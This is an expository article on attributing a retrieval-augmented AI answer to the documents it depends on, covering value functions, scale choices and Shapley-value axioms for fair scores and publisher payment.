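# Dividing an AI answer fairly among the retrieved documents it depends on

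## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and what it means to depend on one

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to a question and gives both to a language model, which then writes an answer. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these contain nothing about yesterday's news or a company's private files. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for a system that searched Wikipedia. The idea has since spread to ordinary web search and shopping. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) give the examples of Google's AI Overview, ChatGPT Search and Amazon's summaries of customer reviews, where people now read a model's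 summary instead of the documents themselves.

An answer generated from retrieved documents usually depends on some of them more than others. A reader may want to know which documents matter most so they can check the answer, and a publisher may want to know how much the answer depends on its documents so it can ask for payment. Context attribution scores each part of a model's input text by how much it contributed to the output. Cost-sharing theory, developed in economics for problems like splitting the bill for a shared project, provides conditions that a fair set of scores should meet.

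### From a question to an answer

Before any question arrives, software cuts a collection of documents into chunks and builds an index of them. A retriever then searches the index for chunks relevant to each question. Some retrievers match the words of the question against the words of each chunk; others turn both into vectors (lists of numbers) and return the chunks whose vectors best match the question's. Many systems use both methods and merge the results. A slower, more precise reranker may then reorder the candidates. A few of them, often five or ten, go into the prompt, the text that the model reads, along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes simply joining the question and documents in this way as the default, since it works with any model that can take a long enough prompt.

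In that pipeline the designer fixes the steps in advance. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so documents arrive over several rounds. Attribution can treat both cases alike by starting from the documents in the prompt when the model writes its final answer. But a document that only led the model to its next search may then receive no credit, even though the system would never have found the page the answer depends on without it.

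The documents form an ordered list, and the order can change the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that one between five positions. On English questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 6.8 percentage points for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. So order now matters little for large models, at least in English. It can still affect the documents' scores. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that scores were higher near the front of the list when the prompt described the documents as ranked, and evened out when the experimenters shuffled the documents. Higher scores near the front are not necessarily a bias, because a decent retriever puts the useful documents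 first.

With the prompt in place, the model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the system picks one. Write q for the question, D for the ordered list of documents, and R for an answer made of the tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₘ. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

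p(R | D, q) = p(r₁ | D, q) × p(r₂ | D, q, r₁) × … × p(rₘ | D, q, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Long answers have very small probabilities, so researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The formula is useful for attribution because it works on an existing answer. We can keep R fixed, remove a document from D, and compute the new probability of the same words. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores a single statement within the answer using only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, with the earlier part of the answer left in place. However, if the first sentence of an answer names a city, the model can repeat the name in the third sentence even with every document removed, and the third sentence will then seem not to depend on the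 documents.

Attribution was simpler in the 2020 system. Lewis and colleagues ran the model separately on each document and averaged its predictions for the next token, weighting each document by its retriever score. This showed how much of each token's probability came through each document. One of their examples is a quiz clue about Hemingway. The document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the model began that title, and another document dominated at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the documents' shares evened out. The model no longer depended on either document, and a version without retrieval, given only "The Sun", completed the title from its parameters.

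Current systems put all the documents in one prompt, where no such weights exist. Every token can draw on all the documents at once and on the model's own parameters, so someone has to estimate each document's share from outside the model.

### One number per document

Given a question, a list of n documents and an answer the model has produced from them, the task is to assign n numbers φ₁, …, φₙ, one to each document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call each unit that receives a number a source, and note that it could also be a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Here a source is a retrieved document unless the text names something smaller.

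This definition is very permissive. It requires only that each number reflect the source's "importance" to the answer, so a rule that gives every document 1/n has the right form, as does one that counts the words each document shares with the answer. To judge whether a set of scores is right, we first have to say what the scores should measure. There are at least three candidates, and people regularly confuse them.

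### Citation, support and dependence

A citation is part of the output, such as a bracketed number after a sentence or a list of sources below the answer. The model may write it along with the answer, or another program may add it later. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system of the second kind, in which a separate module picks out the retrieved documents that directly support the answer's claims and lists only those. Switching the module off left the quality of the answers unchanged and raised the average number of listed documents from 2.31 to 5.00. The shorter list is surely easier for a reader to use, but the module chose it by comparing texts after the answer was final.

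The module checks support, meaning how well a source's content backs a statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support by testing whether an ordinary reader would agree that "according to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The test doesn't involve a language model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make the same observation about what they call corroborative attribution, noting that the same sources would support a sentence if a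 different model had produced it.

Dependence is how much a model's output would change if a source were absent. Worledge and colleagues called this sort of attribution "contributive" and had training data in mind, asking what a model would have produced had it never trained on a given text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the documents in a prompt, where the experiment takes far less compute because one only has to delete a document and run the model again.

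A document can support an answer that barely depends on it, as an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows. Someone asks for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin" and cites Document 1. The citation is correct, but any current model would have given the same answer with no documents at all. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with Document 1 in the prompt and 0.98 without it. The answer then depends very little on the document it cites. If someone instead asks for the renewal date in a client's contract, the probability of the right answer might fall from 0.95 to 0.01 when the contract is removed. The citations look the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them how much each answer depends on its document.

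Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its parameters and then finds a document that agrees.

A statement can also depend on a document that doesn't support it. If a model misreads a document and makes a false statement as a result, a search for support will find nothing in the prompt, but removing the document would make the statement much less likely. Dependence is therefore the right thing to measure when tracing the source of an error.

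Models sometimes cite retrieved passages for claims that appear to come from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, typically a year, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model kept the original value. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory by this test. In the four larger models, those claims carried citations about as often as claims that followed the passages. The exact rates deserve little weight because they rise with the size of the falsification. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was close to the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. But the similar citation rates are still evidence against the idea that a citation records where a claim came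 from.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a partial explanation from inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They supplied a one-line document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", asked for the capital of Uganda, and compared the model's internal activity with a run on an irrelevant document. By copying activity from one run into the other, they could see which parts of the network decided whether a citation marker followed the answer. Much turned on whether the same name, here "Uganda", occurred in both document and question. The model's internal representation of the answer word was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. This is one small model on one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently, but it shows how a correct citation can come about with no link to the way the answer did.

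An answer depends on a document if it would have been different without that document, so a model can use a document without its answer depending on it. Abbas and colleagues tested 220 claims that one model could produce with no passages at all. When the passages contained a false value, the model switched to it for 191 of them. In those cases the model had the fact stored but followed the passage anyway. With the true passage in place, deleting it would often have changed little, because the model could have supplied the fact from memory. Attribution methods based on removal measure only whether the answer would have differed without the document. This seems the right choice for most purposes, since the effect of a removal can be observed, but it means that a low score doesn't prove the model ignored a document.

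Researchers estimate dependence in three main ways. Removal methods delete or mask documents, singly or in random groups, and record how far the probability of the answer falls. Averaging methods, of which the Shapley value is the best known, measure how much a document adds to many different subsets of the others and take the mean. The third group uses the model's internal calculations. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a document's tokens, and attention methods measure how heavily the model weights those tokens while generating the answer.

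### When a ranking is enough

Some uses of the scores need only their order. A reader checking an answer opens the highest-scoring document, then perhaps the next. An engineer investigating a wrong answer does much the same. Pruning also needs only a ranking, since it means keeping the highest-scoring passages and asking the question again without the rest. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that this improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For all these uses, scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 work as well as 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

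If a dollar of advertising revenue is divided according to the scores, the top document gets 90 cents under one of the same two sets and 40 cents under the other. Payment requires amounts, and so does any comparison of sources across many answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that one document may be essential to a rare question while another is moderately useful for a popular one, so a fair total has to add up contributions from different questions. Ranks cannot be added this way, because the third-ranked document in an answer that would have failed without its documents may well have contributed more than the top-ranked document in an answer the model could nearly have written unaided. Rescaling each answer's scores to sum to one makes the problem worse, if anything, because it removes the difference between answers that depended entirely on their documents and answers that barely used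 them.

Amounts also have to be more complete and repeatable than rankings. If a method overlooks the fourth most important document, a reader loses little, but the document's publisher loses the whole fee. Worledge and colleagues note that a scheme to compensate authors needs consistent scores. If two runs on the same question and answer divide the credit differently, the payment depends partly on luck. Paying every retrieved document the same would give stable amounts, but it would ignore dependence. Amounts that track dependence require a unit for measuring contributions and a zero that means the same thing from one answer to the next.

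## The quantity that is divided among the documents

Every set of scores divides some quantity among the documents, so we first have to choose a measure of how much of the answer a group of documents provides. This measure is the value function v(S), where S is the set of documents included in the prompt. Eight retrieved documents form 256 such sets, from the empty set ∅ to the full list D, and each has its own value. A document's marginal contribution to a set is the increase in v when the document is added to it. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both use marginal contributions. Gradient and attention scores are computed without v(S), but researchers still check them against it.

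The choice of v comes before the choice of rule and can easily matter more. For instance, a document that the model misread gets a high score if v measures how likely the model is to give its wrong answer, but a negative score if v measures how good the answer is, because the answer improves without the document. Both scores are correct, since each measures the document's effect on a different quantity.

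### Keeping the original answer

Much of the research on context attribution uses the log-probability of the original answer:

v(S) = log p(R | S, q)

R is the answer the model gave with all the documents in the prompt, and we compute the probability that the model would give R with only the documents in S. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the actual earlier tokens of R, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compute Shapley values for ten-document prompts.

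Because R is already known, the model can process all of it in one forward pass (a single run of the network over the text), whereas writing a new 200-token answer takes 200 sequential steps. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), leave-one-out scores need one pass for each source and one for the full prompt, so eight documents take nine passes. Computing the values of all subsets would take 256 passes.

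The method needs token probabilities, however, and *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that many proprietary models return only text. The company running the model can do the calculation, but a publisher who wants to check that company's payments usually can't.

Long answers also have lower log-probabilities than short ones, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens. This changes no document's share within a single answer, because every v(S) shrinks by the same factor. It does affect comparisons between answers, such as whether a document that supports a long explanation can receive more credit than one that supports a single date.

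The main weakness of this v is that it measures exact wording. Nematov and colleagues asked a model about the traditional greeting in Blimpton, an invented place, and gave it two documents that stated the same fact in different words. The answer used A's phrase, "touching elbows", when document A came first, and B's phrase, "the elbow-touch greeting", when B came first. Either document would have been enough to answer the question. But if we hold the first answer fixed, A alone will probably make those exact words more likely than B alone would, so A will get more credit for its phrasing.

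### Probability, logarithm or logit

Even with the answer held fixed, we have to pick a scale for its probability, p. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a linear model to the effects of removals, and a linear model can predict numbers below 0 or above 1. They therefore use the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which maps the interval between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line.

The amounts depend heavily on the scale. In the earlier examples, removing the document lowered the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.98 for the question about Germany's capital and from 0.95 to 0.01 for the question about a client's contract.

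| Scale | Fall without the Berlin document | Fall without the contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.94 | 94 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.010 | 4.55 | 449 |
| Logit | 0.70 | 7.54 | 11 |

The contract gets 449 times as much credit as the Berlin document on the logarithmic scale, but 11 times as much on the logit scale. The Berlin document gets more credit on the logit scale because removing it doubled the chance of some other answer, from 1% to 2%. That seems a poor basis for payment, since the reader would almost certainly have seen the same answer without it. For long answers, the two scales give nearly the same results, because the answer's probability p is tiny and 1 − p is close to 1.

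*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the answer fixed, but compares the model's whole probability distribution over the next token with and without a given sentence. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between 0 and log 2 for each token, and adds this up over the answer. The divergence detects changes among the words the model didn't choose, which the log-probability can miss, but it requires even more access to the model because it uses the full distribution at every step. It also has no sign, so a sentence that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

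### Comparing new answers with the original

Someone who can see only the model's text can have it write a new answer from each subset and measure how similar that answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures, including the similarity of embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and tests of whether one answer implies the other. These measures handle paraphrases much better than scoring a fixed answer does, but their results differ. When two of the text-based measures were used to rank the parts of the input, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.75 on a summarization task and 0.83 on question answering. Rankings based on log-probabilities differed clearly from those of all the text-based measures.

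Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where they are available. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more thought a text-similarity measure explained the summaries better. This is weak evidence about what the summaries depend on, because the practitioners could judge only which explanation looked right.

Generating new answers also brings chance into v, because models usually sample their tokens and the same documents can produce a different answer each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this affects Shapley values. The calculation uses each v(S) several times, with a plus sign for documents inside S and a minus sign for documents outside it. If every use draws a new answer, the terms no longer cancel and the scores need not add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it makes the scores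 add up again, but it doesn't make them more accurate, because an unrepresentative answer then affects every term that uses it.

*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) instead uses the randomness in the model's answers. It samples several answers for each set of documents and computes their semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree in meaning and high when they differ. Within one question, the document that makes the model's answers most consistent when supplied alone gets the highest score. The problem is that semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. If the model always answers "Berlin" with one document and always answers "Bonn" with another, the entropy is the same for both.

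Gerami and colleagues planted false documents and collected the wrong answers that followed. Their score ranked the planted document first in 77% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Prompting a model to identify the planted document worked in 73% to 87% of cases, so the extra sampling added little accuracy.

### Grading new answers

Another option is to grade the quality of a new answer without comparing it to the original. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the usual practice of comparing the new answer with a known correct one, which works on a benchmark but not for a live question. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) describe using a second language model, the judge, to grade the answer from each subset. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that a platform could also use readers' ratings, clicks or time spent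 reading.

In their experiment, Ye and Yoganarasimhan had GPT-4o summarize each of the 255 non-empty subsets of a set of eight Amazon reviews, then grade each summary four times, from 0 to 10, on how well it covered the relevant information. This took 1,275 calls to the model and cost about $1.30 per question. Summarizing caused about 53% of the random variation and grading about 47%. Averaging the four grades reduces only the variation from grading.

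Grades can be assigned without access to the model's probabilities, and they are closer to what a customer pays for. However, they can completely miss an answer's dependence on a document. Suppose someone asks for a good restaurant in Lyon and the model recommends one described in document 2. Without document 2, it recommends an equally good restaurant from document 5. The grade stays the same, so this comparison gives document 2 no credit, even though the model would not have named the first restaurant without it.

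Judges can also be very inconsistent. Patel and colleagues show two answers that both call the writer Connie May Fowler a memoirist and mention the same two memoirs as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the first answer a mean grade of 0.3 and the second 1.0. The model had written the first from four relevant documents and the second from the same kind of set plus one irrelevant document. On these grades, the irrelevant document would have a marginal contribution of 0.7.

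Averaging would not have helped, because each answer received the same grade in all ten runs. Small differences in wording consistently affected the judge's grades. This is a single pair of answers, and the paper's main experiments used small, cheap models as judges, so a stronger judge may well do better. But a Shapley calculation with eight documents needs grades for hundreds of slightly different answers, and a few errors of this size would distort the shares.

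### Counting the answer's key points

Patel and colleagues avoid grading whole answers by having a language model split the original answer into key points. The model then scores each document from 0 to 1 for how well it supports each point. A set of documents is worth the best support it contains for each point, added up with weights:

v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × maxᵢ∈S sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is document i's support for point j and wⱼ is the point's weight. With eight documents and three key points, this takes 24 support scores, after which every v(S) is plain arithmetic. It requires no probabilities and no new answers, and the formula makes Shapley values cheap to compute.

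However, this method measures whether a document supports the answer, not whether the answer depends on it. The Berlin document gets full credit because the method never runs the answering model without it to see whether the answer changes. The result also depends on how the model splits the answer into points. If one document gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives his album's release date, neither alone supports the point that he was 25 when it came out. Both documents earn credit only if the two dates appear as separate points.

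Under this v, a second document that confirms a point adds nothing unless it supports the point more strongly than the first. Patel and colleagues suggest a variant that gives some credit for each extra confirmation, which would make sense when independent sources support a contested claim. They also warn that this variant would reward copies of the same article.

### The empty prompt, missing documents and order

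In Shapley's original theory, v(∅) = 0 because a team with no members produces nothing, but a language model can still answer without documents. Naudot and colleagues therefore measure v(∅) as a baseline and divide v(D) − v(∅) among the documents. Subtracting the same number from every v(S) leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. If the contract is the only document in the prompt, v(D) is −0.05 and v(∅) is −4.61 on the log scale, which leaves 4.55 to divide. When the model already knows the fact, v(∅) is high and little remains to divide. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines such cases.

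The baseline depends on the prompt's instructions. A model told to use only the documents may refuse to answer when it gets none, even if it could answer correctly from its training, which makes v(∅) low. Such instructions can also affect the values of other subsets. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 followed their warnings against filling gaps so strictly that it refused to answer even when the documents were sufficient.

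There is also more than one way to remove a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete its text and mention a placeholder as an alternative, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the text with a mask or with words from another language model. Deletion moves the later documents forward and may change their numbers. If the original answer cites "[3]" and document 3 has become document 2, the answer becomes less probable for a reason unrelated to the documents' content. A mask keeps the other documents in place but gives the model a prompt unlike any it would normally get. Deletion seems the better default, since a prompt with fewer documents is still ordinary. Neither method quite reproduces what would have happened if the retriever had missed the document, because the next candidate would probably have taken its place.

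Finally, S is an unordered set, so its documents must be put in some order for the model to read. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, the prompt lists them in descending order of relevance. If the documents keep the same relative order in every subset, eight documents have 256 values, one for each subset. If every ordering counted separately, there would be 109,601 values.

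The Shapley value does not by itself correct for a document's position in the prompt. It averages over the orders in which documents join the set, and these needn't match the order in the prompt. When C joins before A, the prompt containing both can still list A first. Patel and colleagues shuffle the documents before each call to the model, so that no document always has the best position. Shuffling is fairer to publishers, but keeping the original order is better for explaining the answer a reader saw.

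### Two small examples

Real values are noisy, so it helps to have examples with round numbers. Suppose someone asks when a contract renews and what it costs, and a perfect answer is worth 10. Documents A and B both give the renewal date, worth 6, and document C gives the price, worth 4:

v(∅) = 0

v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 6

v(C) = 4

v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 10

In the other example there are only two documents, D and E, and neither is any use alone:

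v(∅) = v(D) = v(E) = 0

v(DE) = 10

Nematov and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil, an invented country. One document names the capital, Savrak, and another says that the weather in Savrak is sunny. Answering the question requires both documents.

The documents in these examples are related in three ways. A and B show redundancy, because they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values (6 against 12). A and C show complementarity, because each provides its own part of the answer and their values add up (6 + 4 = 10). D and E show synergy, because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values (10 against 0). Economists often use "complements" for things that raise each other's value, but here we call that relationship synergy. If v(∅) isn't zero, we subtract it from every value before making these comparisons.

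Pure synergy is probably rare in practice. When Nematov and colleagues tested questions that needed two documents, the document containing the final answer consistently scored higher than the one that linked it to the question. This is probably because a model given only "Weather in Savrak is sunny" can guess that Savrak is the place the question is about, so that document has some value alone.

The scale can also affect whether two documents are redundant or synergistic. Suppose the original answer has probability 0.1 with no documents, 0.2 with either of two documents, and 0.35 with both. In plain probabilities, each document adds 0.1 alone and together they add 0.25, more than the sum of 0.2, so they are synergistic. In natural logarithms, each adds 0.69 alone and together they add 1.25, less than the sum of 1.39, so they are redundant.

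The key-point formula rules out synergy. It can reproduce the example with A, B and C exactly, using two key points with weights 6 and 4. But if D and E each have no value alone, neither supports any key point. The formula counts only the best support for each key point, so it must also give the pair a value of zero.

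## Shapley's four axioms and what they require of document scores

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide what a group produces among its members. He listed axioms, or conditions that a fair division should meet, and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe that rule, the Shapley value, as the dominant way to value contributors to joint work.

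Game theorists call the members players and a set of players with a value function v a game. Here the players are the n retrieved documents, and each answer has its own game. A rule takes any game and returns a score φᵢ(v) for every document i. As before, we subtract v(∅) from all the values, so v(∅) = 0 and v(D) is the value added by the full list D.

### The axioms

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full list:

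Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(D)

Symmetry requires equal scores for two documents that are interchangeable, meaning that each adds the same amount to every set that contains neither of them:

φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j

The null player axiom requires a score of zero for a document that adds nothing to any set:

φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S

Additivity concerns two games with the same documents. If we add the games together, set by set, each document's score in the combined game must be the sum of its scores in the separate games:

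φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w)

Shapley's original list had only three axioms. One of them combined the efficiency and null player axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. Applied to documents, it requires that if a group of documents accounts for all the value in a game, the scores within that group add up to that value.

### The formula

To compute the Shapley value, imagine the documents joining the prompt one at a time. Credit each with the rise in v when it joins, then average over all n! possible orders:

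φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ_π [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

where π runs over the orders and Pᵢ is the set of documents that come before i in π.

Many orders put the same set S before document i. If S has s documents, there are s! ways to arrange them before i and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. Grouping those orders gives the other common form:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

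where S runs over all the sets that don't contain i. Each size of S gets the same total weight, 1/n. With eight documents, one eighth of a document's score comes from its effect alone in the prompt and one eighth from its effect when the other seven are already there. The 35 possible sets of three share another eighth.

In the contract example, documents A and B both give the renewal date, worth 6, and C gives the price, worth 4. Three documents can join in six orders:

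| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The subset form gives the same result. A adds 6 to the empty set, which has weight 1/3, and 6 to {C}, which has weight 1/6. It adds nothing to {B} or {B, C}, so its score is 6 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/6 = 2 + 1 = 3.

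In the other example, documents D and E are worth 10 together and nothing on their own. (D is a single document here, not the full list.) Whichever document joins last adds 10, and each joins last in half of the orders, so each gets 5.

### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

The usual proof breaks a game down into simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group T, a set of documents is worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Documents outside T add nothing, so they get zero by the null player axiom. Documents in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and those scores add up to 1 by efficiency. If T has |T| documents, each therefore gets 1/|T|. If the group is worth c instead of 1, each gets c/|T|, even if c is negative.

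There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty group. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, shows that none of them is a combination of the others, and it follows that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. We can find the weights by starting with single documents and working up. The weight c_T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside T. Additivity then gives every document's score in the original game:

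φᵢ(v) = Σ c_T / |T|, adding over the groups T that contain i

In the contract example, the weights are 6 for {A}, 6 for {B}, 4 for {C}, −6 for {A, B} and zero for all the others. The −6 corrects for counting the renewal date twice. A and B split that correction equally, so each gets 6 − 3 = 3. For D and E, the only non-zero weight is 10 for the pair, which they split equally, 5 each.

This proves that at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms, and the Shapley formula satisfies them. Efficiency, for example, holds because the successive changes in v add up to v(D) whatever order the documents are added in.

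Shapley proved the theorem for superadditive games, in which two separate groups are always worth at least as much together as apart. Redundant documents such as A and B break that condition. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, gave a simpler proof that covers all games, the version needed for research on documents.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms still determine the scores if we apply them only to the game in question, the smaller games within it, and the sums and differences of these. This largely answers the objection that a platform's rule needn't behave well on every possible game because the platform will never encounter most of them.

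### Should the scores add up to the whole answer?

Efficiency is easy to defend for payments, because if an answer earns a dollar for its sources, the scores should add up to a dollar. Leave-one-out scores don't do this. They add up to 4 in the contract example, because removing either A or B changes nothing, and to 20 in the example with D and E, because removing either one destroys all the value.

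Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the name "efficiency" is a little misleading. Putting everyone in one group is sure to be efficient in the economic sense only if the game is superadditive. Suppose document F gives a product's current price and document G an outdated one. If v measures the answer's quality, F alone might be worth 10, G alone 4, and both together only 6, because the model hedges between the two prices. The axiom requires the documents' scores to sum to 6, even though the platform could have had an answer worth 10 by leaving G out.

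The Shapley value gives F 6 and G zero. If G alone were worth only 2, F would get 7 and G −1. Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that negative scores are rare in practice and suggest removing a document with a negative score from that question's list. Removing G raises F's score to 10, the value of an answer based on F alone, which the reader never saw. The higher score matters if the platform adds F's scores across many questions, but not if it is dividing fixed revenue, since F gets all of it either way.

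Budgets require efficiency, meaning that the shares add up to the total, but this axiom is much harder to justify for explanations. A reader who wants to know which document to check has no particular need for scores that add up to a total.

### Should a copy earn as much as the original?

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation, another site rewrites it, and the retriever finds both versions. If either version would serve the model equally well, symmetry requires equal scores, even though the newspaper did the reporting, because the value function doesn't include who did the work. Ye and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that fairness could also depend on what the content cost to produce, which their framework leaves out.

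A platform that wants to favour originals needs outside information about which documents are originals. One way to use it is to average over only some of the orders. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) does this to explain predictions, using orders in which known causes join before their effects. If A is the original and B the copy, we keep only the three orders in which A joins before B. The scores become 6 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. But someone must establish which page came first, and a copy still gets full credit whenever the retriever misses the original.

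Symmetry requires equal scores for two documents only when they add the same value to every set of the other documents. Two copies of the same text can add different values because they appear at different places in the prompt, so their scores can differ.

### Should a document that changed nothing get zero?

The null player axiom applies only to a document that adds nothing to any set of documents, and it requires that document's score to be zero. Document A adds nothing once B is in the prompt, but it isn't null because it adds 6 to an empty prompt. The page naming Berlin as Germany's capital is nearly null.

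Under the null player axiom, a document that never adds value to the answer scores zero. Its publisher might still want payment, since the platform fetched the page and the model read it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan mention Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl marketplace, where the charge doesn't depend on whether the content affects an answer. A platform could combine such an access fee with Shapley payments, but the fee would have to stay separate from the scores. Without the axiom, a platform could divide the value equally among all retrieved documents, because an equal split satisfies the other three axioms. On their Amazon reviews, Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that equal splits differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average.

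With real models, a document's marginal contribution is hardly ever exactly zero, because even an irrelevant page slightly changes the probability of the answer. But the Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so if they are all within 0.02 of zero, the score is too.

### Should credit add up across facts and questions?

The contract game is the sum of a game about the renewal date and a game about the price. A and B share 6 in the first, and C gets 4 in the second. Under additivity, each document's scores for the separate facts add up to its score for both facts together. Patel and colleagues rely on this when they compute Shapley values for each key point of an answer and add them up. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use it to add a document's scores across questions, and to combine measures of quality, such as coverage and accuracy, with weights the platform chooses.

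Without additivity, scoring each question separately could give a publisher a different total from scoring a month's questions together, even if the documents and answers were the same.

Additivity is especially convenient when v is the log-probability of a fixed answer, because a document's scores for the sentences then add up to its score for the whole answer. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so each sentence has its own game, and these games add up to the game for the whole answer. This doesn't work for plain probabilities, which multiply across sentences.

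Game theorists often regard additivity as the weakest of the four axioms. Serrano sees little ethical content in it and treats it as a mathematical property that simplifies the computation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the sum of two games usually means little when explaining a prediction. For documents, the sum is meaningful if the values are in a unit that we can sensibly add, such as revenue from two questions. Log-probabilities from two unrelated questions can be added, but it is far from clear that the total measures anything worth paying for.

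Kumar and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies every axiom except additivity. It gives null documents zero and divides the value equally among the others. If document H adds 9 to any set and document J adds 1, each gets 5. Few people would call that fair, which suggests that additivity rules out something objectionable, even if it isn't the most natural way to express the objection.

### Young's monotonicity axiom

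Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, found a more natural condition. Compare two games, v and w, with the same documents. If document i adds at least as much to every set in v as it does in w, its score in v must be at least as high:

φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w) if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S

Young called this strong monotonicity and proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it along with efficiency and symmetry. These three properties therefore imply additivity and the null player axiom.

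The condition implies that a document's score can depend only on its own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, each score must be at least as high as the other, so the scores are equal. The equal-split rule from Kumar and colleagues violates the condition. It gives H a score of 5 when J adds 1 and a score of 9 when J adds nothing, although H adds 9 in both cases.

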